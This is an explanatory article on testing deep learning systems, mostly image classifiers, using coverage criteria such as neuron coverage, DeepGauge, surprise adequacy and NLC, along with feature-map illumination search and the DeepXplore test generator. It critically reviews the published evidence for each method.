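# Testing deep learning systems with coverage criteria and illumination search

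## What it means to test a trained network

A deep learning system is any software that contains at least one deep neural network. Testing it means running it on chosen inputs to find the ones on which it goes wrong. The network is the hard part to test because a training procedure derived its rules from examples. A tester cannot read the program to see which cases it handles, so they have to run inputs and keep track of how much they have tried.

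Software engineers have developed two ways to track what a set of tests has covered. Coverage criteria measure how much of the network's internal activity the tests have triggered. Illumination search maps inputs by interpretable features, such as the thickness of a pen stroke or the curvature of a road, and looks in each cell of the map for the input on which the network performs worst.

### A network that reads digits

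The usual small example is a classifier of handwritten digits. Its data come from MNIST, a public collection of 70,000 greyscale images, each 28 pixels square and labelled from 0 to 9. The classifier takes an image's 784 brightness values and returns a digit.

The network consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed activation function. One common activation function, ReLU, turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive sums unchanged. The function's output is the neuron's activation, which goes to neurons in the next layer. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time until the network's outputs on the training images match the labels as closely as possible. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), who introduced neuron coverage in *DeepXplore*, count 268 neurons in LeNet-5, a classic digit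 network, and 94,059 in one of their networks for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

The last layer of the digit classifier has ten outputs, one per digit. The softmax function takes the exponential of each output and divides it by the sum of all ten exponentials, which gives ten positive numbers that add up to one. Testers commonly read these numbers as confidence levels, and the network's answer is the digit with the highest number. An image of a 5 might get 0.50 for "5" and 0.46 for "6". The answer is right, but the network could mistake a slightly different 5 for a 6. Weißl, Abdellatif and colleagues (2024), in *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing*, use a 5 that resembles a 6 to argue that testers should focus on inputs where two classes nearly tie.

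### What a held-out test set leaves out

Developers normally test a network by training it on part of the labelled data and measuring its accuracy on the rest, which is the share of those inputs it classifies correctly. MNIST comes with 60,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. The LeNet-5 that Pei and colleagues trained reached 98.96% accuracy, so it misclassified about 104 of the 10,000 test images.

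The result on the test images is a good estimate of how the network will do on more images of the same kind, but not on other kinds, because the training and test images come from one collection and both lack whatever it lacks. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) points out that such datasets often do not fully represent what a system will meet in the field, and that collecting larger ones with correct labels is often very expensive or not feasible.

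Pei and colleagues use a clown's face to show how random testing can miss an error. In their example, a network sorts photographs into faces and cars, with one neuron that responds to noses and another that responds to red. If the network goes wrong only when both are strongly active, a random sample of photographs will almost never reveal the error, because red noses are rare. The researchers also found a real error in a steering network built on Nvidia's DAVE-2 design. The network correctly steered left when given a picture of a bend, but steered right, towards the guardrail, when given a slightly darker version of the same picture.

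Accuracy is also a single number, so it would be the same whether the 104 mistakes were unrelated or the same mistake repeated.

### Coverage in ordinary software

Programmers can't try every input to an ordinary program either, so they developed coverage criteria. A coverage criterion lists things to exercise and counts how many of them a test suite has exercised. Line coverage lists the lines of the program. Branch coverage lists the outcomes of each decision, so an "if" is fully covered only when tests have made its condition both true and false.

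The list makes an otherwise endless task finite. Testers can track progress by the percentage of items covered, aim new tests at the items left over, and stop when they reach a target percentage. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 89 papers, finds that network testing also uses coverage to measure how thorough the tests are, guide the production of new ones, and decide when to stop.

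Suppose a program misbehaves only when its input is one particular number out of several billion. Random tests will almost never hit that number, but a branch coverage report shows a branch that no test has entered, which the tester can then inspect. Full coverage does not prove a program correct, since a line can work for one value and fail for another. Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021) write in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity* that high coverage raises confidence because more of the program's paths have run.

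Line and branch coverage are almost useless for measuring how thoroughly a network has been tested. The code that runs a digit classifier makes the same short series of library calls for every image, and only the values it computes differ. In *Testing machine learning based systems*, a review of 70 studies, Riccio, Jahangirova and colleagues (2020) note that a single input usually covers all of the code.

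Pei and colleagues measured coverage on fifteen networks, giving each one ten random inputs from its test set. Every network reached 100% line coverage, but the share of neurons whose output passed a threshold at least once was below 34% in all of them. It was 25.7% for LeNet-5 and 0.3% for the largest ImageNet network. They concluded that counting these neurons is a much better measure of how comprehensive a test suite is. The experiment shows only that ten inputs leave most neurons below the threshold. A measure can be hard to max out without being useful, so separate evidence is needed on whether the inactive neurons have anything to do with undiscovered mistakes.

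### Failures and faults

A failure, or misbehaviour, is an input on which the system's output differs from what was expected, for example when it misreads a digit or steers a car out of its lane. A fault is the defect that causes failures. In ordinary software, a fault is typically a wrong instruction in a line of code that the developer can find and correct.

A deep learning system can be faulty because of its training data or settings, even if every line of code is correct. *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems* (Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues, 2019) catalogues such faults, using 1,059 items from the programming sites GitHub and Stack Overflow and interviews with 20 researchers and practitioners. The catalogue includes training sets that are too small, classes with too few examples, wrong labels, a badly chosen learning rate (the size of the steps by which training adjusts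 the weights) and forgotten preprocessing. In a survey of 21 other developers, 95% had run into problems with training data, more than for any other category. Coding errors also occur and can be hard to notice. One interviewee had loaded data with its dimensions in the wrong order, and the program still ran.

One fault can produce any number of failures. Suppose a digit classifier misreads 7s with a bar through the stem because its training set contains hardly any. A tester who tries a hundred barred 7s gets a hundred failures but has found one fault, which a batch of new training images might repair. A tester with ten failures, each for a different reason, has learned much more. An automatic tool can inflate the count further, because tiny changes to one failing image can produce as many more failing images as anyone wants.

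The ratio in this example is about what Aghababaeyan and colleagues estimated for a real network. Their LeNet-5 had a low accuracy of 87.85% and misclassified 9,270 of the 70,000 MNIST images. Grouping these images by visual similarity and by correct and predicted digit gave 85 groups, averaging around a hundred failures each. They treated each group as one fault.

Images that look alike may fail for different reasons, so 85 is an estimate. To check the method, they took two networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, and retrained each on most of the images in one group at a time. The retrained networks then classified about two thirds of that group's remaining images correctly, against less than a third of the images in other groups. This is decent evidence that the groups correspond to causes, though the improvement in other groups suggests the causes overlap. The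 check also covered only the ten largest groups for each network. In *CAFD*, Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and Briand (2026) apply the same method to an ImageNet network and estimate that it has 5,801 faults. They call comparing testing techniques by failure rate highly misleading.

Researchers disagree about whether a failure always implies a fault. Aghababaeyan and colleagues say that it does. *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) objects that no network can guarantee to classify everything correctly, so a misclassification does not by itself establish a bug. Riccio and colleagues hold that some wrong predictions are unavoidable, and that the fault lies in a surrounding system that does not register the network's uncertainty and take precautions. The objection that a misclassification may not be a bug is persuasive for a single smudged digit that people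 would argue over, but much less so when a network misclassifies a hundred clear 7s with a bar through them.

### Who decides what is right

To find a failure, a tester needs a way to decide whether an output is right, which is called an oracle. A square root program is easy to check by squaring its output and comparing the result with the input. No such formula exists for checking which digit an image shows, which is why people train networks for the task. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues describe the lack of automatic oracles as a bottleneck for automated testing in general. Without a specification to check against, a person has to judge each output, which is slow and costly.

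Test generators, programs that produce new test inputs automatically, can make far more inputs than people can label. Most avoid this problem by making small changes to a seed, an existing input with a known label, and assuming that the label stays the same. For example, a 5 from MNIST with a slightly thicker stroke should still be a 5. If the network classifies it as a 6, the generator records a failure without anyone having to label the new image. The assumption can fail, since enough small changes will turn a 5 into a real 6 or into a scribble that isn't a digit.

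Pei and colleagues' tool, DeepXplore, uses a different oracle. It runs several networks trained for the same task and searches for inputs on which they disagree. This removes the need for labels, but it misses mistakes that all the networks share. Mistakes are easier to detect in driving, because a simulator can measure how far the car is from the centre of its lane.

### Functional testing and security testing

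Functional testers look for failures on inputs that are likely to occur in use, such as unfamiliar handwriting, while security testers look for failures that an attacker could cause. The attacker's typical tool is the adversarial example, an input that the network gets wrong after a change too small for a person to notice.

Riccio and Tonella place generators that alter pixels directly, including DeepXplore and the similar tool DLFuzz, mainly on the security side of testing, arguing that such corruptions rarely occur in the real world unless a camera malfunctions. Weißl and colleagues make nearly the same distinction, but use the term robustness instead of security. They place DeepHyperion on the functional side because this illumination search tool reshapes a digit's strokes to produce a new digit instead of a damaged copy. Methods that expose a network's weakness to small changes also differ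 in aim. An attack looks for a specific error near a given image, whereas coverage-guided testing, as *NPC* (2022) describes it, tries to exercise more of the network's decision logic to find more varied errors.

The two purposes overlap. DeepXplore can darken a whole image or add small black patches that imitate dirt on a lens, and both can happen to a car's camera without any attacker. A malware detector faces attackers in normal use. But the two purposes call for different inputs, and a good result on one kind does not guarantee a good result on the other.

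### Two things to cover

Line coverage is useless for testing a network, so testers need to count something else. Neuron coverage counts the neurons whose output exceeds a threshold on at least one test. Measuring it requires access to the network's internals, which a customer who has bought a proprietary model may not have. The results are also hard to use, because a developer who learns that some neuron has never been active still does not know what sort of image would activate it, or what would go wrong if it did. Zohdinasab, Gambi and colleagues (2021) likewise object in *DeepHyperion* that coverage reports do not show which features of the input might have caused a misbehaviour.

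Zohdinasab and colleagues instead propose covering the features themselves. A feature can be structural, which is a property of the input, such as the boldness of a digit, or behavioural, which is a property of how the system responds, such as the path a car takes along a road. Two features form a grid called a feature map. Each cell holds the input with those feature values that comes closest to causing a failure or, if any fail, the one that fails worst. A developer can see from the map, for instance, that failures cluster among bold digits with broken strokes. However, people must first decide which features matter and how to measure them, which they admit can be difficult when inputs and outputs are complex.

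Either way, the effort is worthwhile only if covering more finds more faults. Guo and colleagues write that coverage-guided testing rests on a version of this assumption, that tests are more likely to uncover errors when they explore more of a network's behaviour. In ordinary software, this depends on a second assumption, that inputs which run the same code tend to succeed or fail together, so one test can stand in for many. Aghababaeyan and colleagues argue that the second assumption does not hold for networks. Adversarial examples show why, since a network may classify one image correctly and an almost identical one wrongly.

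The same concern applies to feature maps. Two 5s of equal boldness belong in the same cell, but the network may misclassify only one of them. Illumination search partly addresses this by continuing to look for inputs in each cell that the network handles worse, instead of stopping at the first one it finds.

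## Measuring coverage inside the network

A tester with access to a network's internals can record the output of every neuron on every test. For LeNet-5, which has 268 neurons, the 10,000 MNIST test images produce 2.68 million numbers. A coverage criterion reduces these numbers to one score, and the proposed criteria differ mainly in how much of the information they keep.

### Neuron coverage

Neuron coverage keeps very little: for each neuron, only whether its output exceeded the threshold on at least one test. (The formula that Pei and colleagues print requires this of every test, but their text and experiments require it of only one.)

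Suppose a network has four neurons and a tester runs two inputs:

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First input | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Second input | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.3 | 0.0 |

At a threshold of 0.25, the tests cover neurons 1, 2 and 3, so neuron coverage is 3/4. At a threshold of 0.75, the same tests on the same network cover only neuron 1, so coverage is 1/4.

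The coverage score also depends on how neuron outputs are scaled. In some networks, different layers produce outputs on very different scales, so Pei and colleagues rescale each layer's outputs for each input, mapping the lowest to 0 and the highest to 1. If the four neurons form one layer, the second input's outputs become roughly (0.38, 1, 0.46, 0). Neuron 2 now passes the 0.75 threshold, and coverage rises from 1/4 to 2/4. With this rescaling, every input covers at least one neuron in each layer, however weakly the layer responds.

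Pei and colleagues checked whether the neurons an image activates are related to what it shows. They ran 200 pairs of digits through LeNet-5, where a typical image activated about 84 neurons. Two images of the same digit shared 74 active neurons on average, compared with 46 for two images of different digits. So a test suite with more kinds of digit will tend to cover more neurons.

### The threshold and the network

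Pei and colleagues ran the full MNIST test set of 10,000 images through three sizes of the same family of digit classifier. With the threshold at 0.75, the images covered 57.7% of the neurons in LeNet-1, 76.4% in LeNet-4 and 83.6% in LeNet-5. The same test set would therefore meet an 80% coverage requirement on LeNet-5 but fall far short of it on LeNet-1. When they compared neuron coverage with line coverage, using only ten random images, LeNet-5 had the lowest neuron coverage of the three.

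Other researchers' figures vary just as much. In *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018) ran the same 10,000 images through a digit classifier with 320 neurons and got 42.73%, even though they used a lower threshold of 0.5. In *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021) report that the CIFAR-10 training images alone cover 100% of a ResNet, a common type of image classifier, at a threshold of 0.2. *NPC* cites an experiment in which only a few inputs were enough for 100%. Once the score reaches 100%, testers can't use it to judge whether another test adds anything.

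A neuron coverage score means little without the threshold, scaling and network used to compute it. It is most useful for comparing test suites on the same network with the same settings.

### Dividing up each neuron's range

*DeepGauge* (Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2018) proposed five criteria that keep more of the information. Three of them use each neuron's normal range, which runs from its lowest to its highest output on the training data.

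k-multisection neuron coverage divides the normal range of each neuron into k equal sections and counts the sections that at least one test reaches:

k-multisection coverage = sections reached, over all neurons ÷ (k × number of neurons)

In the four-neuron example, if every range runs from 0 to 1 and k is 5, each section is 0.2 wide. Neuron 1 reaches its fifth and second sections, and neuron 2 reaches its first and fourth. Neuron 3 reaches its second section twice and neuron 4 reaches its first section twice, but a repeated section counts only once. The score is 6/20.

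Neuron boundary coverage measures how many regions outside the neurons' normal ranges the tests reach. Each neuron has two such regions, one below its lowest training output and one above its highest, so the score is the number of regions reached divided by twice the number of neurons. Strong neuron activation coverage counts only the upper regions and divides the number reached by the number of neurons. In the example, both scores are zero. If neuron 1 had never gone above 0.8 in training, its output of 0.9 would make boundary coverage 1/8 and strong activation coverage 1/4.

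The other two criteria compare neurons within a layer. Top-k neuron coverage is the share of neurons that rank among the k highest in their layer on at least one test. If the four neurons form a layer, top-1 coverage is 2/4, because neuron 1 is highest on the first input and neuron 2 is highest on the second. Top-k neuron patterns is the number of different combinations of top-k neurons, taken across all layers, that the tests produce. This count is 2 here, whereas the other criteria are percentages.

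Ma and colleagues applied all five to the MNIST test set. Their results for two of the networks show how much the settings matter:

| Criterion and setting | LeNet-1 | LeNet-5 |
|---|---|---|
| k-multisection, k = 1,000 | 64.5% | 68.5% |
| k-multisection, k = 10,000 | 37.3% | 37.2% |
| Boundary, range as observed in training | 43.3% | 8.6% |
| Boundary, range widened by one standard deviation at each end | 8.7% | 1.1% |
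| Strong activation, range as observed | 38.5% | 14.9% |
| Top-k, k = 1 | 61.5% | 49.3% |
| Top-k, k = 3 | 92.3% | 72.4% |
| Top-k patterns, k = 1 | 76 | 1,136 |
| Top-k patterns, k = 3 | 3,716 | 9,684 |

The number of test images limits some of these scores. One image puts each neuron into at most one section, so 5,000 images can reach at most half of 10,000 sections. Ma and colleagues used 5,000 images for their ImageNet networks, so their k-multisection scores of 13.5% for VGG-19 and 22.8% for ResNet-50 at k = 10,000 are out of a possible 50%. Top-k pattern counts, by contrast, nearly reached their maximum of one per image. On both ImageNet networks, the 5,000 images produced 4,999 patterns even at k = 1, so the criterion measured little beyond the number of images.

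Ma and colleagues argue that the criteria are useful because scores rise when they add adversarial examples to the test set. On LeNet-4, one attack raised boundary coverage from 9.1% to 16.2%. But adding these examples also doubled the test set from 10,000 to 20,000 images, and adding images can never lower any of these scores. Without a comparison against 10,000 extra ordinary images, it is hard to say how much of the rise comes from the images being adversarial.

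### Surprise coverage

All of these criteria score a set of tests and give little information about any one test. As Kim and colleagues point out, a single input that stays within the normal ranges always has a k-multisection coverage of 1/k. If the input goes outside those ranges, the score drops slightly but doesn't show how far outside it went. They wanted a number for each input's surprise, meaning how different it is from the network's training data.

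They start with the activation trace, which is the list of neuron outputs that an input produces. The likelihood version of surprise estimates how common such a trace was in training. It uses kernel density estimation, which puts a small bell-shaped curve around the trace of each training input and averages the heights of all the curves at the new trace:

f(x) = (1/N) × Σ K(a(x) − a(xᵢ))

Here a(x) is the trace of the new input, a(xᵢ) is the trace of training input i, N is the number of training inputs and K is the curve. Likelihood-based surprise is −log f(x), so it grows as the trace gets rarer. Using every neuron would take too much computation, so Kim and colleagues use a single layer and drop the neurons whose output hardly varies. For classifiers, they compare an input only with training inputs that the network put in the same class, because an image can be typical of digits in general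 but unusual for a 7.

The distance version is simpler. Among the training inputs in the class that the network predicted, it finds the one whose trace is nearest to the new input's trace and measures the distance between them. It then measures the distance from that training input's trace to the nearest trace in any other class. Surprise is the first distance divided by the second. If the distances are 2 and 4, surprise is 0.5. A higher ratio suggests that the new input lies closer to the border between classes. The method needs classes, so Kim and colleagues don't apply it to networks that output a steering angle.

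Surprise is a property of one input and has no maximum. To turn it into coverage, the tester picks an upper bound U, divides the interval from 0 to U into n equal buckets and reports the share of buckets that contain at least one test. Suppose U is 2, n is 10 and three tests have surprise 0.5, 0.55 and 1.3. The first two fall in the third bucket and the last falls in the seventh, so surprise coverage is 2/10. A high score requires a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Since each input fits in only one bucket, a suite needs at least n tests to reach 100%.

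The bound is meant to exclude inputs that are very surprising but irrelevant, such as a traffic sign given to a classifier of animal photographs. Kim and colleagues chose the bounds by hand. For the likelihood version, they used 2,000 for MNIST, 100 for CIFAR-10 and 5 for one of the steering networks. The coverage percentage depends on these choices, just as neuron coverage depends on its threshold.

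There is good evidence that surprise itself measures something real. Accuracy was lower on the more surprising test images in both MNIST and CIFAR-10. A detector based on distance surprise also separated adversarial examples from ordinary MNIST images almost perfectly, scoring between 96.97% and 99.38%, where guessing would score 50%. On CIFAR-10 it scored between 71.66% and 92.84%.

How well likelihood surprise separates adversarial images from real ones can depend heavily on the layer. For one attack on MNIST, it scored 99.48% in the first layer but 37.96% in the last hidden layer, where the adversarial images were less surprising than the real ones.

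Kim and colleagues also retrained networks on 100 adversarial or synthetic images chosen from wider or narrower ranges of surprise. The widest of the four ranges gave the best result in 13 of 23 set-ups, compared with about six expected by chance. In the other ten, a narrower range did at least as well.

### Neuron path coverage

Neuron coverage gives every neuron the same weight, whether or not it influenced the network's decision. *NPC* introduces neuron path coverage, which counts only the neurons that mattered to the decision.

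Layer-wise relevance propagation, a method for explaining a network's output, identifies the neurons that contribute most to a prediction. It starts with the score of the predicted class and divides it among the neurons in the previous layer according to how much each contributed. It repeats this layer by layer back to the input, and the shares in each layer always add up to the original score. The neurons with the largest shares in each layer form the input's critical decision path.

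Every training input has such a path, which is too many to compare with. The method therefore groups similar paths within each predicted class and merges each group into one abstract path. It then compares each new test with the abstract path for its group, using either which neurons are on the path (the structure-based version) or the values those neurons take (the activation-based version). A test raises the score if it produces a different path, or a familiar path with different values.

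The paths seem important to the network's decisions. When the researchers masked the outputs of the neurons on them, an average of 98.9% of predictions changed. A drawback is that this criterion requires the network's weights, while the other criteria require only the neurons' outputs.

### Neural coverage (NLC)

Yuan and colleagues argue that the older criteria share a mistake, which is to treat the neuron as the unit of computation. Neurons in a layer work on the input together and their outputs rise and fall together, so they think a criterion should describe the layer as a whole. They set out eight requirements. A coverage criterion for networks should:

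1. describe the continuous output of a neuron precisely, where a threshold of 0.25 treats 0.3 and 0.9 as the same;
2. capture the correlations between neurons;
3. analyse how the outputs of a layer are distributed;
4. take density into account, because typical behaviour is crowded into some regions of the output space and unusual behaviour falls in the sparse ones;
5. be able to use knowledge from the training data, which shaped the network's behaviour;
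6. work as a series of matrix operations, which current hardware does quickly (rewriting the older criteria in this form made them over 100 times faster);
7. be cheap to update when a new test arrives;
8. have no hyperparameters, meaning settings such as a threshold or k that the user has to choose.

They judge that none of twelve earlier criteria meets the first requirement and that their own criterion, neural coverage (NLC), meets all eight. Because they also wrote the requirements, NLC's perfect score isn't independent evidence in its favour. Still, some of the requirements clearly matter in practice. Distance-based surprise coverage, which compares each test with every training input, took more than 12 hours on one ImageNet test suite, while the criteria that are quick to update took minutes.

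NLC measures how widely a layer's outputs spread. For a single neuron, it uses the variance, which is the average squared distance of the outputs from their mean. For a pair of neurons, it uses the covariance, which is positive if the two outputs tend to rise together and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises. A layer of m neurons has m × m of these values, because each neuron's variance counts as its covariance with itself. A layer's score is the average of their absolute values, and NLC is the sum of all layers' scores.

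In the four-neuron example, neuron 1 has a mean of 0.575 and a variance of about 0.106. Neuron 2 has a variance of about 0.076, and the covariance of the two is about −0.089. Neurons 3 and 4 never change, so their variances and covariances are zero. The covariance of neurons 1 and 2 appears twice, so the absolute values add up to 0.36, and dividing by 16 gives 0.0225.

It is hard to say whether 0.0225 is high or low, because the scale varies widely across real networks. Yuan and colleagues measured how much the CIFAR-10 test set increased NLC beyond the level reached by the training data, and got 1.03 on ResNet50, 0.61 on MobileNet-V2 and 403.95 on VGG16.

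### Monotonicity, order independence and boundedness

Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed criticism of NLC in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, arguing that it lacks three properties that make a number usable as coverage. Two of the researchers, Jinhan Kim and Shin Yoo, had also proposed surprise coverage, one of the criteria that did badly in Yuan and colleagues' comparison.

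Monotonicity means that adding tests never lowers the score. A coverage score should be monotonic because new tests can't undo what the old ones exercised. Variance is not monotonic. Suppose two tests give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10. The mean is 0 and the variance is 100. Adding two tests with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers the variance to (100 + 100 + 25 + 25) ÷ 4 = 62.5.

Yuan and colleagues knew about this, so they update the score only when a new test would increase it. That solves the first problem, but the same tests can now give different scores in different orders. If +10 and −10 come first, the score is 100 and the other two outputs are ignored. If +5 and −5 come first, the score is 25, and adding +10 and −10 raises it to 62.5.

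Kim and colleagues measured the effect of test order by shuffling test sets 20 times and comparing the highest and lowest NLC. On CIFAR-10, the lowest was between 0.84% and 4.22% below the highest, depending on the network. On ImageNet, the gap was between 7.46% and 10.42%. These gaps are too small to affect the most lopsided comparisons in Yuan and colleagues' results, where one suite scores fifty times as high as another. But they matter when a developer wants to know if this week's tests are slightly better than last week's, or has to meet a fixed target. Using a fixed order would make the score repeatable, though the order would still be arbitrary.

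Boundedness means that the score has a known maximum. NLC has none, so developers can't express it as a percentage or use it to tell when to stop testing. Yuan and colleagues left out a maximum on purpose. They argue that nobody can eliminate all mispredictions and that a score of 100% would falsely suggest that the tests had explored everything. They advise developers to push NLC as high as they can. Kim and colleagues reply that a coverage criterion is supposed to set requirements that a test suite either meets or doesn't, and that developers need a goal even if they rarely reach 100%.

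The older criteria have all three properties because they divide outputs into a fixed list of things to reach. Once a test reaches a section, it stays reached, whatever order the tests run in. Surprise is unbounded too, and it became a coverage criterion only when Kim, Feldt and Yoo added a bound and buckets. There is a trade-off between the two sides' demands because a fixed list requires someone to choose a threshold, a k or a bound, which Yuan and colleagues' first and eighth requirements rule out. Kim and colleagues think a continuous measure based on volume might satisfy both sides, but would take a lot of computation and be harder to interpret.

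They also question what NLC measures. In every network and dataset they tried, the last layer contributed over 89% of the total, so NLC mostly describes that layer. They suggest reporting each layer separately. One could defend the result because deep layers hold the most meaningful information, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge, but Yuan and colleagues meant NLC to describe all layers.

Adding up absolute values also hides the structure that the second requirement was meant to capture. Kim and colleagues give an example with three neurons, each with a variance of 4. In one case, neuron 2 has a covariance of 1 with each of the others. In the other, neurons 1 and 3 have a covariance of 2 and neuron 2 is independent. The absolute values add up to 16 in both cases. Kim and colleagues propose using the determinant of the matrix instead, which measures the volume that the outputs spread over and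 is 56 in the first case and 48 in the second. But the determinant is zero whenever even one neuron in the layer never changes, as in the four-neuron example. Kim and colleagues say that it wouldn't provide the three missing properties either.

### Ranking test suites

To show that one criterion is better than another, researchers need test suites whose quality they already know. Yuan and colleagues made two by adding faint random noise to copies of 100 images from a test set. The first suite was the same size as the test set, and the second was ten times larger. They reasoned that a good criterion should rank the real test set first, the large noisy suite second and the small noisy suite last.

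The large noisy suite scores highest on most of the older criteria. On ResNet50 with CIFAR-10, neuron coverage at a threshold of 0.75 rose by 2.15 percentage points with the real images and by 4.54 with the large noisy suite. NLC rose by 1.03 with the real images and by 0.47 with the noisy suite. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the older criteria depend on the number of tests rather than their variety.

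Kim and colleagues object that there is no single correct ranking by diversity, because two images that look the same to a person can produce very different activity in a network. To provide a counterexample, they compared the average neuron activity of noisy suites with that of the real test set. Suites built from 100 random images came very close to the test set's average, and only suites built from a single cluster of similar images were far off.

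This argument is weaker than it looks, because a test suite can match another's average activity without matching its variety. Similarly, a random sample of 100 people can match a country's average height without containing anything like its full variety of people. "Diverse" still needs a definition before anyone can rank suites by it, but for a tester who wants many different kinds of failure, 10,000 different photographs are surely a better starting point than noisy copies of 100.

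The second disagreement is about the power to reveal faults. Yuan and colleagues took 1,000 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and applied adversarial changes too weak to alter the network's predictions. They argued that this perturbed set should score below the full test set, since it is a tenth of the size and the changes cause no mispredictions. NLC ranked the sets this way every time, but boundary coverage did not. On ResNet50, one perturbed set raised boundary coverage by 3.33 percentage points, while the full test set didn't raise it at all. Yuan and colleagues take this as a sign that boundary coverage reacts to any unfamiliar disturbance, harmful or not.

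Kim and colleagues reply that coverage differs from the power to reveal faults. A suite of only extreme cases can find many faults and still leave most normal behaviour untested. They add that the perturbed images may be good tests, because the changes push them towards the border between classes, where a slightly faulty network is more likely to misclassify them.

To test this, Kim and colleagues used the tool DeepCrime to create 101 mutants, which are versions of a CIFAR-10 network, each with a planted fault. A test suite kills a mutant if it exposes the fault. The original test set killed 44 mutants and the perturbed set killed 46, which they say directly contradicts the assumed ranking.

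A gap of two mutants can't show that the perturbed set is better. The paper reports no significance test. In the best case for the perturbed set, it killed the same 44 mutants as the other set and two more. If the suites were equally good, each mutant killed by only one of them would be equally likely to be killed by either, so the same suite would kill both extra mutants half the time. If the suites disagreed on more than two mutants, the evidence would be weaker still.

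The result does suggest that the perturbed set isn't much worse, which would be enough to cast doubt on a ranking that Yuan and colleagues treat as certain. But even this depends on the size of the set, because their ranking relied partly on the perturbed set being ten times smaller. Kim and colleagues say they perturbed the original test set, but not how many images they used. If they perturbed all 10,000, they tested a different claim. They call their experiments preliminary, and recommend judging criteria on real or planted faults, or on a series of suites in which each contains the one before, so that it's clear which suite is stronger.

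### Guiding a test generator

Most objections to NLC concern its use for judging whether a test suite is adequate. A generator that changes an image and checks whether the score went up doesn't need a maximum or a percentage. Kim and colleagues accept that NLC could be useful for guiding such a generator, apart from its problem with monotonicity, and they describe this part of Yuan and colleagues' study as properly designed.

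Yuan and colleagues started from 1,000 test images and repeatedly changed them by blurring, rotating and similar operations, keeping a new image if it raised the coverage score. On ResNet50 and CIFAR-10, using NLC as the score produced 10,000 images, of which the network misclassified 8,716. Neuron coverage produced only 1,817 images, with 1,063 misclassified, and k-multisection coverage produced none. When every random change was kept regardless of coverage, the network misclassified 4,730 of 10,000 images.

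The images generated under NLC's guidance were also slightly more natural by two standard automatic measures, and the network's wrong answers on them were spread more evenly over the ten classes. Automatic limits also controlled how many pixels could change and by how much, so the researchers were assuming that the 8,716 images kept their original labels. Many of those images may also expose the same fault.

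## Generating tests that raise neuron coverage

A test generator can raise neuron coverage by calculating which change to an image would activate a chosen neuron, or by trying random changes and keeping the images that activate neurons that earlier tests did not. Researchers built the best-known tools of both kinds between 2017 and 2019. Most later generators, including the one Yuan and colleagues used to compare criteria, adapt these tools.

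### DeepXplore

DeepXplore starts with a seed that several networks all put in the same class, c. It picks one of the networks at random and changes the image to lower that network's confidence in c while keeping the others' confidence high. It also tries to activate a randomly chosen neuron that no test has activated so far. Pei and colleagues combine these aims in one number, which the tool tries to make as large as possible:

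objective(x) = Σ Fₖ(x)[c] − λ₁ × Fⱼ(x)[c] + λ₂ × fₙ(x)

Here x is the image, Fⱼ(x)[c] is the chosen network's confidence that x belongs to class c, the sum runs over the other networks, and fₙ(x) is the output of the inactive neuron. A larger λ₁ puts more weight on changing the chosen network's answer, and a larger λ₂ puts more on coverage.

Suppose three networks classify a seed image as "5" with confidences of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.85, DeepXplore has picked the third network, and the inactive neuron's output is 0.1. With λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 0.1, the objective is 0.90 + 0.80 − 0.85 + 0.01 = 0.86. If a change to the image shifts the confidences to 0.85, 0.75 and 0.30 and the neuron's output to 0.4, the objective rises to 1.34, and the third network probably no longer classifies the image as "5".

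DeepXplore finds such changes with the gradient, which gives the rate at which the objective would rise as each pixel got brighter. Training uses the same kind of calculation to adjust the weights, but DeepXplore keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image in small steps. When the chosen network disagrees with the rest, the tool saves the image, records which neurons the image activated and moves on to the next seed.

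An unrestricted gradient search would change each pixel separately and produce something like noise, so DeepXplore limits the changes. Its lighting rule averages the gradient over all pixels and brightens or darkens the whole image by the same amount. A second rule allows changes only inside one small rectangle, as if something were blocking the lens, and a third only darkens a few tiny patches. For Android apps, DeepXplore may add entries to the manifest (the file that declares an app's permissions and components) but not remove any, so that the app still works.

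With 2,000 seeds, DeepXplore found 827 disagreements for LeNet-5 and over 1,960 for each ImageNet network. To see what coverage contributed, Pei and colleagues ran the tool on MNIST three times with λ₂ at 0, which switches the coverage term off, and three times with λ₂ at 1:

| | Average distance from seed | Neuron coverage | Disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1, coverage off | 237.9 | 69.4% | 871 |
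| Run 1, coverage on | 283.3 | 70.6% | 776 |
| Run 2, coverage off | 194.6 | 66.7% | 789 |
| Run 2, coverage on | 253.2 | 67.8% | 680 |
| Run 3, coverage off | 170.8 | 68.9% | 734 |
| Run 3, coverage on | 182.7 | 70.2% | 658 |

The distance is the sum of the pixel changes between a seed and the new image. Pei and colleagues call it diversity and conclude that coverage makes the failures more varied. But the distance only measures how far the images moved from their seeds. If the tool darkened every image by the same large amount, the distance would be high even though all the failures were alike. The average distance also varied more among the three runs without coverage than it rose in any run when coverage was switched on.

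Aiming for higher coverage reduced the number of disagreements found every time, by 10% to 14%. Pei and colleagues say this is because the search looks for different failures instead of repeatedly finding ones with the same root cause. That could be true, but the experiment didn't examine causes.

The disagreement oracle works only if the networks differ enough. When Pei and colleagues trained two copies of LeNet-1 on 60,000-image sets that differed by one image, DeepXplore found no disagreement within 1,000 steps. When the sets differed by 10,000 images, it needed 257 steps on average to find one.

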